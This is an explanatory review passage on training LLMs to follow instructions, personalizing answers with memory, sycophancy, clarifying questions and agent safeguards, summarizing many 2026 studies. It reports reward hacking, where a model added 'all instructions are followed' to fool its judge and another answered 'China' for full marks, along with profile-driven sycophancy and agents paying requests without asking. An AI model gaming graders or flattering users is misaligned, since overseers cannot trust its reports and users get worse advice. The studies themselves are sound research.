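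The upper bound is there because repetitive text is easy to predict. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded probable answers, one model's average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

| Average over five set-ups | Before training | Trained on the check alone | Trained with CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with conditions met | 27.0% | 44.9% | 34.6% |
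| Response quality, out of 10 | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Rubric scores better than before training | – | 14 of 45 | 40 of 45 |

CALIF kept less than half of the gain in meeting the conditions, but it avoided the loss of quality. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model was a worse compromise. In the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to restore quality left a gain of less than one point, compared with 6.6 points for CALIF.

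CALIF mostly preserves the quality a model already has. It compares answers with what the starting model tends to write, so a much better answer can miss the bonus if the starting model would rarely write it. Basing the bonus on a larger LLM judge instead raised quality more than CALIF did in both models the researchers compared, but the judge has to run throughout training. They didn't test any of this on models as large as the leading ones.

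### Rewarding content as well as form

Another remedy is to reward the model for the substance of its answer. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick with rubrics another model wrote, and its AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4 to 58.1 percent. Early in the project, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge. The researchers stopped this by adding two criteria to every rubric, one against self-praise and one against answers that end partway through.

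Mehta and colleagues trained a Qwen model with four billion weights on about 900 prompts, each with an expert-written rubric of 10 to 40 criteria, and rewarded it according to the share of criteria it met. On new prompts from the same collection, that share rose from 57.9 to 73.4 percent, about the same as a Qwen model roughly 60 times larger that had not received this training. Scores also rose by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations.

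These gains come from a single training run, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that expert-written data works. Meta had hired Surge to produce the prompts and rubrics for AdvancedIF, although Mehta and colleagues describe the benchmark as independent of their own data. The MultiChallenge result is therefore better evidence that the training improves performance on tests Surge did not help make.

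*LIFT*, by Goldstein and colleagues, combines content and formal requirements in one task. A model drafts a document from an outline, and each section has its own requirements. For example, a section on the history of the ice hockey world championships must explain the tournament's origins, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Following the outline counts for 10 percent of the score and the other requirements for 90 percent, so an empty document in the right format scores very low.

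The 17 models tested include several newer than those in *COMPLEXIF*. When each requirement applied to one section, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.94 out of 1, Claude Fable 5 0.88 and Claude Opus 5 0.87. When there was no outline and the requirements applied to the whole document, all three scored about 0.65. The open model Kimi K3 had the best overall average, 0.90. These scores give credit for each requirement met, so they look much higher than all-or-nothing pass rates.

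Content requirements made a clear difference in training. Goldstein and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on a public set of prompts whose only requirements were checked by a program, and the median length of its answers fell from 114 words to 18. When asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times, it replied "China" and received full marks. The same model didn't collapse into such short answers when it was trained on LIFT's tasks, even on a version without outlines, which looked more like the public set.

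Scoring content kept the model writing real documents. That training raised its score on LIFT from 0.42 to 0.82, but barely improved how well it followed instructions elsewhere, adding less than one point out of 100 on AdvancedIF and on another outside benchmark.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

Benchmark designers often remove the uncertainty that makes real requests difficult. He et al. avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions and had the same person write each prompt and its rubric so that the two would match. Xu et al. replaced what the original users had said about the form of the answer with conditions from a list. A model that scores well on such a test can follow stated requirements, but it may not notice when a prompt leaves one out.

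Mehta and colleagues go further than most by including implicit criteria in their rubrics. Before writing the criteria, the expert restates what the user wants and why. In their example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish. A list of beginner's vocabulary would fit the literal request, but the rubric should reward help at the user's actual level.

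This works when the prompt contains clues. The tenant's request gave no hint that she might move, so an expert writing a rubric for it might include the cost of leaving early but would have no reason to give it more weight than the rent.

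## Experiments on personalization

*Personalization* means adapting answers to one person, using a profile, past conversations or that person's feedback. For example, if the tenant had told the chatbot about her employer's plans a month earlier, a product that stored the fact could have put the cost of leaving near the top of her summary.

### Ways to fit answers to one person

The simplest method is to put a description of the user in the prompt. The user can write it, or software can compile a *memory profile* from old chats. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, built such profiles by having a model read each person's conversations in chunks of about 5,000 tokens and extract details to remember. The profile then goes into the prompt with each new request.

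A long history may not fit in a prompt, or may bury the one useful fact. Retrieval instead searches the history afresh for each request. An embedding model turns the request and every stored note into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Software then compares them by

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

and copies the closest notes into the prompt. A request about ending a lease should score high against a note about moving in April. Some note always scores highest, however, so the search returns something even when nothing in the history is relevant, unless the developer sets a minimum score.

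*Activation steering* alters the model's internal activity while it writes. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ in one quality, such as cautious and adventurous advice, and record its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. The difference between the two sets gives a direction, v. When the model later answers a user who prefers caution, software adds some of that direction to the activations h:

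h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Steering too hard, or in too many directions at once, can make the text incoherent.

A conditioned reward model gives a score r(x, y, u) that depends on the user u, represented by a profile or a set of memories, as well as the request x and the answer y. The same lease summary can therefore score well for a paralegal and badly for the tenant. Developers can use the score in training or to choose among several drafts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes such a model trained on only 291 clear choices between answers.

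A developer can train a small LoRA adapter on one user's writing or choices and load it whenever that user returns. A service with a million users would need a million adapters. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) avoided this in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* by training one adapter for each of 19 values, such as achievement or tradition, and combining the ones that suited each user.

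| Method | Data from each user | Data shared by all users |
|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | A questionnaire or a few remembered facts | None |
| Retrieval | A history that contains the relevant fact | None |
| Activation steering | A profile, to choose the directions | Contrasting pairs of texts for each direction |
| Conditioned reward model | A profile or stored memories | Choices between answers, from many people |
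| One adapter per user | Enough writing or choices to train on | None |

Fine-tuning needs the most examples, usually dozens. Few people would write that many, so the examples would have to come from a long history of use. Steering and adapters also require access to the model's internals, so developers who build on closed models mostly rely on profiles and retrieval.

### Choosing which facts to supply

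Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested whether a model should see everything known about a user or only the part relevant to the request. They described users by their values, using a 57-item questionnaire from cross-cultural psychology. From 959 Americans who had completed it, they selected 152 whose profiles differed as much as possible. An LLM wrote 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict.

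For each request, another LLM rated every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. Software multiplied this rating by the user's score for the value, measured from that user's own average. Suppose the tenant asks whether to accept the transfer to another city:

| Value | Her score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Personal security | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Achievement | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
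| Wealth | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |

The prompt would include an instruction to give advice that favors achievement and security, the values with the two highest products, and a note that wealth matters less to her. It would leave out tradition, her strongest value, because the request doesn't involve it.

An LLM then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, and the researchers measured the correlation between the resulting ranking of values and the user's own. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they have no relation. A separate LLM judge rated how well the reasoning supported the advice. The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

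| Information or method | Match with the user's values | Quality of reasoning, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Supplying selected values worked better than supplying the full profile on both measures. The methods ranked the same by match score with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where selected values scored 0.354 and the full profile 0.214. Adapters and steering brought the answers closer to the user's values, but the LLM judge rated their reasoning as weaker. Human raters found a smaller drop in reasoning quality, from 4.10 with no personalization to 3.88 with adapters.

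The comparison somewhat favors selection, because the same relevance classifier chose the values for the shorter prompt and determined which values counted toward the match. People rated answers written with selected values as expressing those values only 0.19 points more strongly, on a six-point scale, than answers with no personalization. Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately measured consistency with a profile, not whether users liked the advice, and someone who values achievement may still want to hear the case for staying put.

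Matches also varied by value and were weakest for users who put power, status or wealth first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the cautious, considerate manner that developers train into models.

### Preferences that are implied, distant or out of date

A questionnaire gives a clear profile of the user, but ordinary conversation rarely does. A tenant might say that she expects to move in April, or she might only ask about moving trucks one week and schools in Denver the next.

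Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, used a benchmark called RealPref to test how well models follow preferences that users express in different ways. They had GPT-4.1 write conversations for 100 synthetic users with 1,300 preferences in total. Some users stated a preference outright, some mentioned it while discussing something else, some hinted at it through metaphor or emotion, and some revealed it over several sessions as they described an experience. An LLM judge scored whether later answers recognized and fitted the preference.

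Scores fell as the preferences became less explicit and the history grew longer. The drop was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which followed preferences best, so their scores had the most room to fall. Apart from the history's length, the distance between the preference and the question also affected scores. In two histories of 142,000 tokens each, models did worse when most of the unrelated conversation came between the two.

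Adding one sentence that reminded the GPT-5 models to consider the user's earlier preferences helped about as much as worked examples or retrieval did at that length. In histories of 247,000 tokens, retrieval helped most. Models also often failed to extend a preference to something new unprompted, such as inferring that a user who buys cruelty-free cosmetics for ethical reasons may want similar cleaning products.

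The test format also affected the results. Multiple-choice scores were high, and Guo and colleagues suspect that models could pick out the option that differed from the other three without knowing the user's preference. When models had to judge whether a single option was suitable, their scores usually moved closer to chance. A benchmark that uses only multiple choice may therefore overstate how well a model personalizes answers it writes itself.

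Synthetic users tend to express themselves more plainly than real ones. Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AlpsBench*, started from 2,500 real conversations with chatbots and had people verify what each one revealed about the user. They scored the facts that models extracted by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of extracted facts that are right and recall is the share of true facts that the model found. The best general model, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 0.67. GPT-4.1 mini found 55 percent of the facts that users had stated directly but only 0.3 percent of those they had implied.

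Storing more doesn't solve the problem. EverMemOS, a memory system built on GPT-4.1 mini, captured 93 percent of the true facts, but only 5 percent of what it stored was correct, for an F1 of about 0.09. A product that stored all of this would record the tenant's move along with many mistakes.

Preferences also change. AlpsBench gave models a set of memories and a new conversation, and asked which memories to keep, add or modify. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.78, and three other models scored within about 0.03 of it. GPT-5.2 also wrote the new conversations, so this part of the benchmark is less natural than the rest.

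In another test, models had to find the one relevant memory in a large pool. With 1,000 irrelevant memories included, DeepSeek V3.2 found the right one 95 percent of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 53 percent. The accuracy of a standard embedding search, which many products use for retrieval, fell to 49 percent as the pool grew. Having a capable model read all the candidates is more accurate, but it takes more computation with every memory the product saves.

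Xiao and colleagues then tested how seven memory systems affected a model's answers. EverMemOS raised the share of answers that correctly used facts about the user from 41 to 72 percent, but the other six lowered it. All seven made the model worse at separating real facts from role-play, so someone who had once pretended to be a student might get a student's résumé. They also made its replies less emotionally suitable, whereas giving the model the correct memories directly raised its emotional score from 2.79 to 3.21 out of 5. The harm therefore seems to come from which memories the systems stored and retrieved, not from the use of personal information itself.

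### When personal details get in the way

A model can give a worse answer by using something it correctly remembers about the user. For example, a user who once asked for explanations suited to an accountant may now want a general overview, so an answer full of accounting examples would be too narrow.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) calls this *over-personalization* and divides it into three kinds. An answer can bring in personal details that the question doesn't call for. It can defer to the user's beliefs even when that makes it less accurate. Answers to different questions can also keep returning to the same detail, so that a user who once mentioned hiking gets answers about hiking when asking for gift ideas, music and weekend plans. The benchmark measures this repetition as one minus the average similarity between answers, again using embeddings.

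Adding any of four memory systems lowered models' overall scores by 26 to 61 percent. Simple retrieval usually lowered them the least. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because a model without memories can't bring them up when they're irrelevant. For avoiding irrelevant details, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system. The difference between the last two scores is more informative, because the model had memories it could misuse in both cases.

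The memory systems often returned notes that were irrelevant to the user's question. Models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention per token as the question. Hu and colleagues tried filtering and compressing the retrieved notes, but this helped only a little and often made useful personalization worse.

The details a benchmark labels irrelevant may not be the ones a user considers irrelevant. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore asked 87 people to compare pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, one written with the person's memories and one without.

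| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly helps | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Pushing models to personalize more made people like the answers less. Preferences also depended on the model. Under the middle instruction, people preferred answers that used memory more often for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.2, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro they chose the answer without memory almost twice as often. The researchers chose the questions on which memory changed the answer most, so these preference rates don't apply to everyday requests, where memory may make no visible difference.

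Automatic graders chose answers with memory much more often than users did. In comparisons where users had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a GPT-5.2 judge and 81 percent for a standard reward model. A developer who tuned a product to either grader would probably add more personal detail than users want.

The researchers then built their own reward model. An LLM proposed features that might explain people's choices, and a logistic regression learned how much each one mattered. The model predicted the choices of new participants 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for the GPT-5.2 judge. Layout influenced people more than relevant memories or justified inferences did. If the answer with memory had one standard deviation more headings than the other answer, the odds that people preferred it rose by 91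 percent. The same increase in the relevance of the memories raised the odds by 47 percent, while unwarranted assumptions about the user lowered them by 18 percent.

### Whether personalization breeds sycophancy

A model can use a profile of someone's beliefs to infer what that person would like to hear. Three studies from 2026 tested whether such profiles make models more sycophantic, with different results.

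Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only *inappropriate agreement*, or failing to challenge a claim that needs correction. They wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to a synthetic person and designed to invite agreement. Fourteen models answered each message with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person just before it.

The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o mini). A profile of a different person had little effect. The matching profile's effect fell to 3.9 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding questions separated the profile from the message.

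Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, did not find that a user profile made models more likely to defer to the user on factual questions. They gave nine models 999 exam questions in law and philosophy, with a user who insisted on a wrong answer. The user's insistence lowered accuracy by about 14 points in philosophy and 15 in law without a profile, and by 15 and 16 with one.

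The profile changed the tone of personal advice. An LLM judge picked the personalized answer as more emotionally validating 65.8 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference, but as more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 26.8 percent of the time. Kelley and Riedl interpret the second result as greater independence. The models may also have brought up the user's personality, which the judge, following its instructions, might count as a new perspective even if it was unsound. In debates, the profile made models more open to the user's position and less confident in their own.

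Jain and colleagues studied 38 students who used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

Adding a memory profile raised that rate by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 mini. It made no clear difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout instead became 25 points more sycophantic when given the student's actual conversations, and 15 points more when given conversations unrelated to the student. That model's results are hard to interpret because long histories sometimes made it produce gibberish, and the researchers had to discard those cases.

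| | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Kelley and Riedl | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the profile | Synthetic person | Random synthetic traits | Student's own chats |
| Link to the question | Question written for that person | None | None intended |
| Task | Respond to a doubtful claim | Exam questions, advice, debates | Judge the user's conduct |
| Measure | Failure to challenge the claim | Wrong answers accepted, or comparison of two answers | No hint that the user was wrong |

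Whether the profile relates to the question probably explains much of the disagreement between studies about factual answers. A random personality is irrelevant to a point of law, so Kelley and Riedl's factual test resembles the condition in which Bhattacharjee and colleagues supplied the wrong person's profile. Both found little change. OP-Bench supports this explanation. Its factual questions contained errors related to the user's profile, and GPT-4o mini's score for resisting those errors fell from 81 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it.

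The studies of advice need another explanation, because Kelley and Riedl used posts from the same forum as Jain and colleagues but found that a profile didn't change how much blame the models assigned. Jain and colleagues told models to personalize their answers, which may explain some of the large increases, whereas Kelley and Riedl didn't tell models what to do with the profile. Jain and colleagues also limited answers to 75 words, while Kelley and Riedl asked for about 250. If a profile leads a model to spend a sentence or two on sympathy, a short answer has less room for criticism. Neither study tested these explanations, which would require giving the same models the same questions with the user's own profile or a stranger's, with and without the instruction, at both lengths.

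The choice of model matters at least as much. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed when given a profile, so a profile doesn't always make a model sycophantic. None of the three studies included models from late 2026, so their averages may not apply to current products.

### Individual preferences and their limits

Many requests for advice have no single right answer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that RLHF trains a model to apply one norm to everyone, although what helps depends on who is asking. Pooled comparisons can even favor an answer that most users don't want, as the Borda result showed. Adapting models to groups is a possible compromise, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who warn that treating a group's members as alike risks stereotyping and profiling. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's own experiment, giving the model a user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity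 brought its answers almost no closer to that user's values.

Individual choices are also noisy, which is a reason to keep pooling some data across people. When ten participants in the memory study judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68 percent of the time. A system that learned from one person's few choices could treat a passing mood as a lasting preference. The study's reward model used each person's memories but learned a single set of weights from everyone's data.

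The arguments for limiting personalization concern the risks it poses when it works. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice matched to someone's values will probably be more persuasive to that person, so a company or campaign could use the same profile to manipulate them. They think such profiles should be used only with informed consent that the user can withdraw, and they want products to tell users when an answer has been tailored to their values. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* adds that predicting someone would like a personalized answer doesn't give a system permission to keep or reveal their information.

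Jain and colleagues asked students to rate explanations of political issues such as immigration and taxes. Explanations written with a student's chat history came closer to that student's politics only when the model had inferred those politics accurately. Students might welcome such explanations, but the researchers worry that users will hear only their own views, which could deepen polarization. They note that much of therapy's value comes from hearing perspectives other than one's own.

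They suggest adjusting personalization rather than ending it. Chatbots could show which memories shaped an answer and let users reduce those memories' influence, and models could offer other perspectives when they detect too much agreement. The tenant could then keep the note about her move and delete one saying that she likes reassurance.

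## Experiments on clarifying questions and longer conversations

A profile helps only if it contains the relevant fact. If the tenant has never mentioned that she might move, the chatbot won't find out unless she brings it up or is asked.

### Why models tend to answer at once

In RLHF, people usually compare single replies. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this does little to reward clarifying questions, even when they would lead to a better result later. A rater might give a decent general summary of the lease six points out of ten, but give "Are you thinking of leaving early?" only two because it contains no summary. Training on those scores favors the summary. If the rater had seen the whole conversation, in which the tenant's reply led to a summary worth nine points, the question would have scored higher than the general summary.

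### When a question is worth asking

Questions take up the user's time, so a model shouldn't ask about everything. A simple rule is to ask when

(q − p) × L > c

where p is the probability that the model's best guess is right, q is that probability after the user replies, L is the loss from a wrong guess and c is the cost of the interruption.

In the example of the tenant who pastes in her lease and writes only, "Can you help me with this?", p is 0.7 if 70 percent of people who do this want a summary. Suppose a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, a question takes one minute, and her reply would raise the chance of success to 95 percent. Asking would then prevent an average of 2.5 wasted minutes, more than the minute it takes. If 90 percent wanted a summary, asking would prevent only half a wasted minute, so the chatbot should just write one.

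A clarifying question is worth more if the chatbot can email her landlord and a mistaken notice would cost her $2,800. Even if the chatbot's confidence that she wants to give notice is already 99 percent, a question that raises it to 99.9 percent saves her $25.20 on average.

The value of a question also depends on why the detail is missing. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and distinguished three situations. In the first, any reasonable choice would satisfy the user, so asking doesn't help. In the second, the user has an answer in mind but hasn't said it, which is where a direct question works best. In the third, the user hasn't decided yet but would recognize a good option. For example, a tenant who can't say how formal her letter should be might easily choose between two drafts.

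### Giving a request in pieces

When a chatbot asks questions, the information it needs arrives over several messages, and models often use it less well than if they had received it all at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* measured this with 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks, on tasks such as writing code, querying databases, solving arithmetic problems and summarizing documents.

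The researchers split each instruction into pieces. The first gave the general goal, and each later piece added a detail. One arithmetic problem began by asking how long it would take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages added that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini played the user, revealing at most one piece per message and wording it to suit the conversation. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so it could make several attempts.

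On average, the 15 models scored 39 percent lower, in relative terms, when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole. When they received the same pieces as a bulleted list in one message, they kept 95 percent of their score with the whole instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

Each model attempted each instruction ten times, which let the researchers separate lost ability from lost reliability. They measured ability by the score at the 90th percentile of the ten runs, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. For a model whose good runs scored 95 and bad runs 70, these changes would lower those scores to about 80 and 27. The model could still do the task fairly well on a good run, but the user can't tell whether a given run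 is a good one.

The models often gave a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer even when later messages should have changed it. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. The two reasoning models did no better than the rest. Their replies were a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces caused the problem. Adding a final message that repeated everything the user had said raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59 to 77 percent, still below the 93 percent it scored when given the complete instruction at the start. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one and put everything in the first message.

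### Repeats on newer models

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, most of them recent, on 414 of the same tasks. The average score fell from 91.7 percent when the models received the complete instruction to 55.4 percent when they received it in pieces. The table shows both scores for four of the newest models.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
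|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96 → 93 | 99 → 99 | 97 → 88 | 98 → 95 |
| Arithmetic | 95 → 77 | 97 → 73 | 95 → 65 | 98 → 56 |
| Using software tools | 87 → 41 | 98 → 38 | 95 → 51 | 94 → 38 |
| Database queries | 94 → 43 | 99 → 42 | 94 → 42 | 93 → 36 |

The loss has almost disappeared for code, perhaps because developers have trained these models heavily on long coding sessions. In the database results, five of the eight models, from the fairly small Gemma 4 26B to Claude Sonnet 5, scored 42 or 43 percent. Models of such different strength would rarely tie so closely, so part of that loss may come from how the conversations or scoring worked.

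Accuracy fell by another 8.1 points when the user proposed a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then rejected it, even though the right answer stayed the same. The rejected proposal appeared in about 60 percent of the new wrong answers. Similarly, if a tenant asks "What if I stayed until June?" and then drops the idea, the model could still put June in her letter to the landlord.

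Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found smaller losses for GPT-5.5 on some tasks. When details arrived in two later messages, its score fell from 99 to 96 percent on arithmetic, from 80 to 76 on database queries, and from 65 to 46 on questions that required searching through documents. Switching twice between related tasks lowered the arithmetic and database scores more, to 87.5 and 65 percent. Restating the user's current request in full at every turn brought the database score back up to 75.

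Both studies took their arithmetic problems from the same collection, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points and GPT-5.5 lost only three. Tack and colleagues used a different model and revealed the details in few steps, but neither study tested whether these differences explain the gap. The evidence suggests that the loss continues in 2026 models and that its size depends heavily on the task and set-up.

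Other work extends the finding beyond these tasks. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than when it answered in a single turn. According to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), the loss remains when software retrieves documents for the model, partly because splitting up a question changes what the search finds. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7 percent on users' opening requests to 68.6 percent on their second follow-ups. However, the judge didn't see some of the evidence from earlier in the conversation, so the fall doesn't cleanly measure how much longer conversations hurt performance.

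### Why a longer conversation need not be harder

Xu and colleagues found no detectable effect of length in conversations with four to ten user messages. Their design explains much of the apparent conflict. The earlier replies were fixed, so the model under test could not guess too early and then rely on its own guess. Even the shortest conversations had four user messages, so the comparison would not detect a loss that had already appeared by the second message.

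*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. The researchers gave five models instructions in pieces, which lowered scores by 14 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 22 for the small model Qwen3 14B. They then replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write its final answer again.

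Deleting the model's old replies raised the average score by only 2.7 points, compared with an average loss of about 19 from splitting the instructions. But scores rose by 22 points on tasks that used software tools and fell by 13 on code, where an earlier draft of the program is probably useful. On tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, 51 percent of the failures became successes and 15 percent of the successes became failures. Some of those answers might have changed on any second attempt. Even so, a product that deleted all of a model's old replies would probably improve some conversations and worsen others.

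### Whether questions uncover hidden goals

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether asking questions helps a model find out what a user wants. They used planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, in which a robot knew only some of the user's goals. The model also saw the plan the user expected the robot to follow, which was based on mistaken beliefs about the starting situation. The model had to name every goal without adding false ones.

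None of the four open models asked a question without being told to, though the prompt told them to identify the goals, which may have discouraged asking. The researchers then told three of the models to ask questions, and a DeepSeek model with the full list of goals replied as the user. The table shows the share of puzzles that two of these three models got completely right, with the same wording for the final request.

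| Puzzle type | Gemma 4 26B, no questions | Gemma 4 26B, with questions | Qwen3.5 27B, no questions | Qwen3.5 27B, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking clarifying questions clearly helped in Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, where the third model, Mistral Small, also improved, from 3 to 7 percent. Results in the other puzzles were mixed and depended on the wording of the final request. With a second version of that request, asking improved Gemma's results in all five types of puzzle and Qwen's in three.

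Qwen's losses show how a user's reply to a clarifying question can mislead a model. Qwen added false goals to 11 percent of its answers when it asked no questions and to 36 percent when it did. The simulated user sometimes gave wrong information. At other times it listed all the goals, so a gain doesn't necessarily mean that the model asked good questions.

### Training a model to ask

The *CollabLLM* method changes what training rewards. It scores a reply by how the conversation turns out:

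1. The model writes different possible replies to the conversation so far.
2. After each reply, another language model plays the user, with a goal in mind, and the conversation continues for a few turns.
3. Each simulated conversation receives a score for success at the task and for engagement, minus a penalty for the amount of text.
4. Training makes the replies that led to higher average scores more likely.

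The penalty is λ times the number of tokens, up to a maximum of 1. If λ is 0.0001, a conversation of 3,000 tokens loses 0.3 points. The penalty serves the same purpose as c in the rule for when to ask, because a question has to improve the result enough to justify the extra reading and writing.

Wu and colleagues trained a Llama model with eight billion weights this way. In simulated conversations about hard mathematics problems, its success rate rose from 11.0 to 16.5 percent, while the amount of text fell by 30 percent. On coding problems, its success rate rose from 9.3 to 13.0 percent. Telling the original model to ask questions raised the rates only to 12.5 and 11.0 percent, respectively, and the model sometimes asked when it didn't need to.

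They also ran a trial in which 201 crowd workers wrote documents with an AI assistant. Those who used the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and spent 10.4 percent less time. This is the best evidence here that asking questions can save people time. But the trained model also offered more suggestions, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from its questions.

A second approach tries to make a model perform as well in conversation as it does with a complete prompt. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models to wait or ask when information was missing, but this stage alone made the models hold back too often. In the second stage, they gave the model a problem in pieces and trained it to bring its token probabilities for the final answer closer to those of the original model when given all the pieces in one prompt. Five models with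 3 to 14 billion weights then reached 92 to 100 percent of their original single-message scores on arithmetic. A similar method from Chen and colleagues raised the average score of four small models by 10.8 points on conversations that included clarifications and changes of mind.

### Agents that act on one reading

An agent that guesses wrong about what a user wants can move money or delete files, rather than just giving a useless answer as a chatbot would. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to "handle" some payment requests. The agent pays them, although the user might have wanted to reject them or just see a list. They distinguish this error from choosing the wrong tool, such as sending $30 to someone instead of requesting it, and from using the right tool with the wrong details.

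The program ProvenanceGuard checks each action before the agent carries it out. It first checks whether the choice of tool is supported by the user's request, the tools' documentation or the results of earlier steps, then does the same for details such as the recipient and amount. Finally, it checks that the request has no other plausible reading. If any check fails, it can stop the action and ask the user.

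On one benchmark, an ordinary LLM judge wrongly allowed 44.3 percent of cases in which the agent departed from the user's intent, while ProvenanceGuard allowed 2.1 percent. On a second benchmark, the judge allowed 32.4 percent and ProvenanceGuard 18.7 percent. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer of the tasks the agent completed successfully, 13.0 percent compared with 31.2 percent for the judge. That is still about one needless interruption in every eight successful tasks, which a user might accept for payments but not for sorting email.

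Anthropic's published rules favor asking about real ambiguity and OpenAI's favor relying on defaults, but both leave much of this to judgment. By the rule above, a default is reasonable for a summary, which the tenant can easily correct, but it is better for an agent to ask before it sends her notice.

### Annoying questions and good guesses

A developer might still prefer a model that guesses, because questions can annoy people and stronger models guess better from the same clues. Extra discussion can also make the answer worse. When Chen and colleagues added two clarifying messages about a requirement that was already settled, average accuracy fell by another 4.4 points.

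However, better guessing can't supply a fact that nothing in the input suggests. A stronger model might infer from the lease that leaving early is expensive, but it still couldn't determine whether the tenant plans to leave.

A model can also answer and state its assumption, as in "I've assumed you'll stay for the full year." The tenant can read this in a few seconds and correct it if it's wrong. After the correction, though, the model may keep parts of its first answer, as models did in the 2025 experiment. Rewriting the summary from a complete statement of what she wants would probably be safer than editing the draft.

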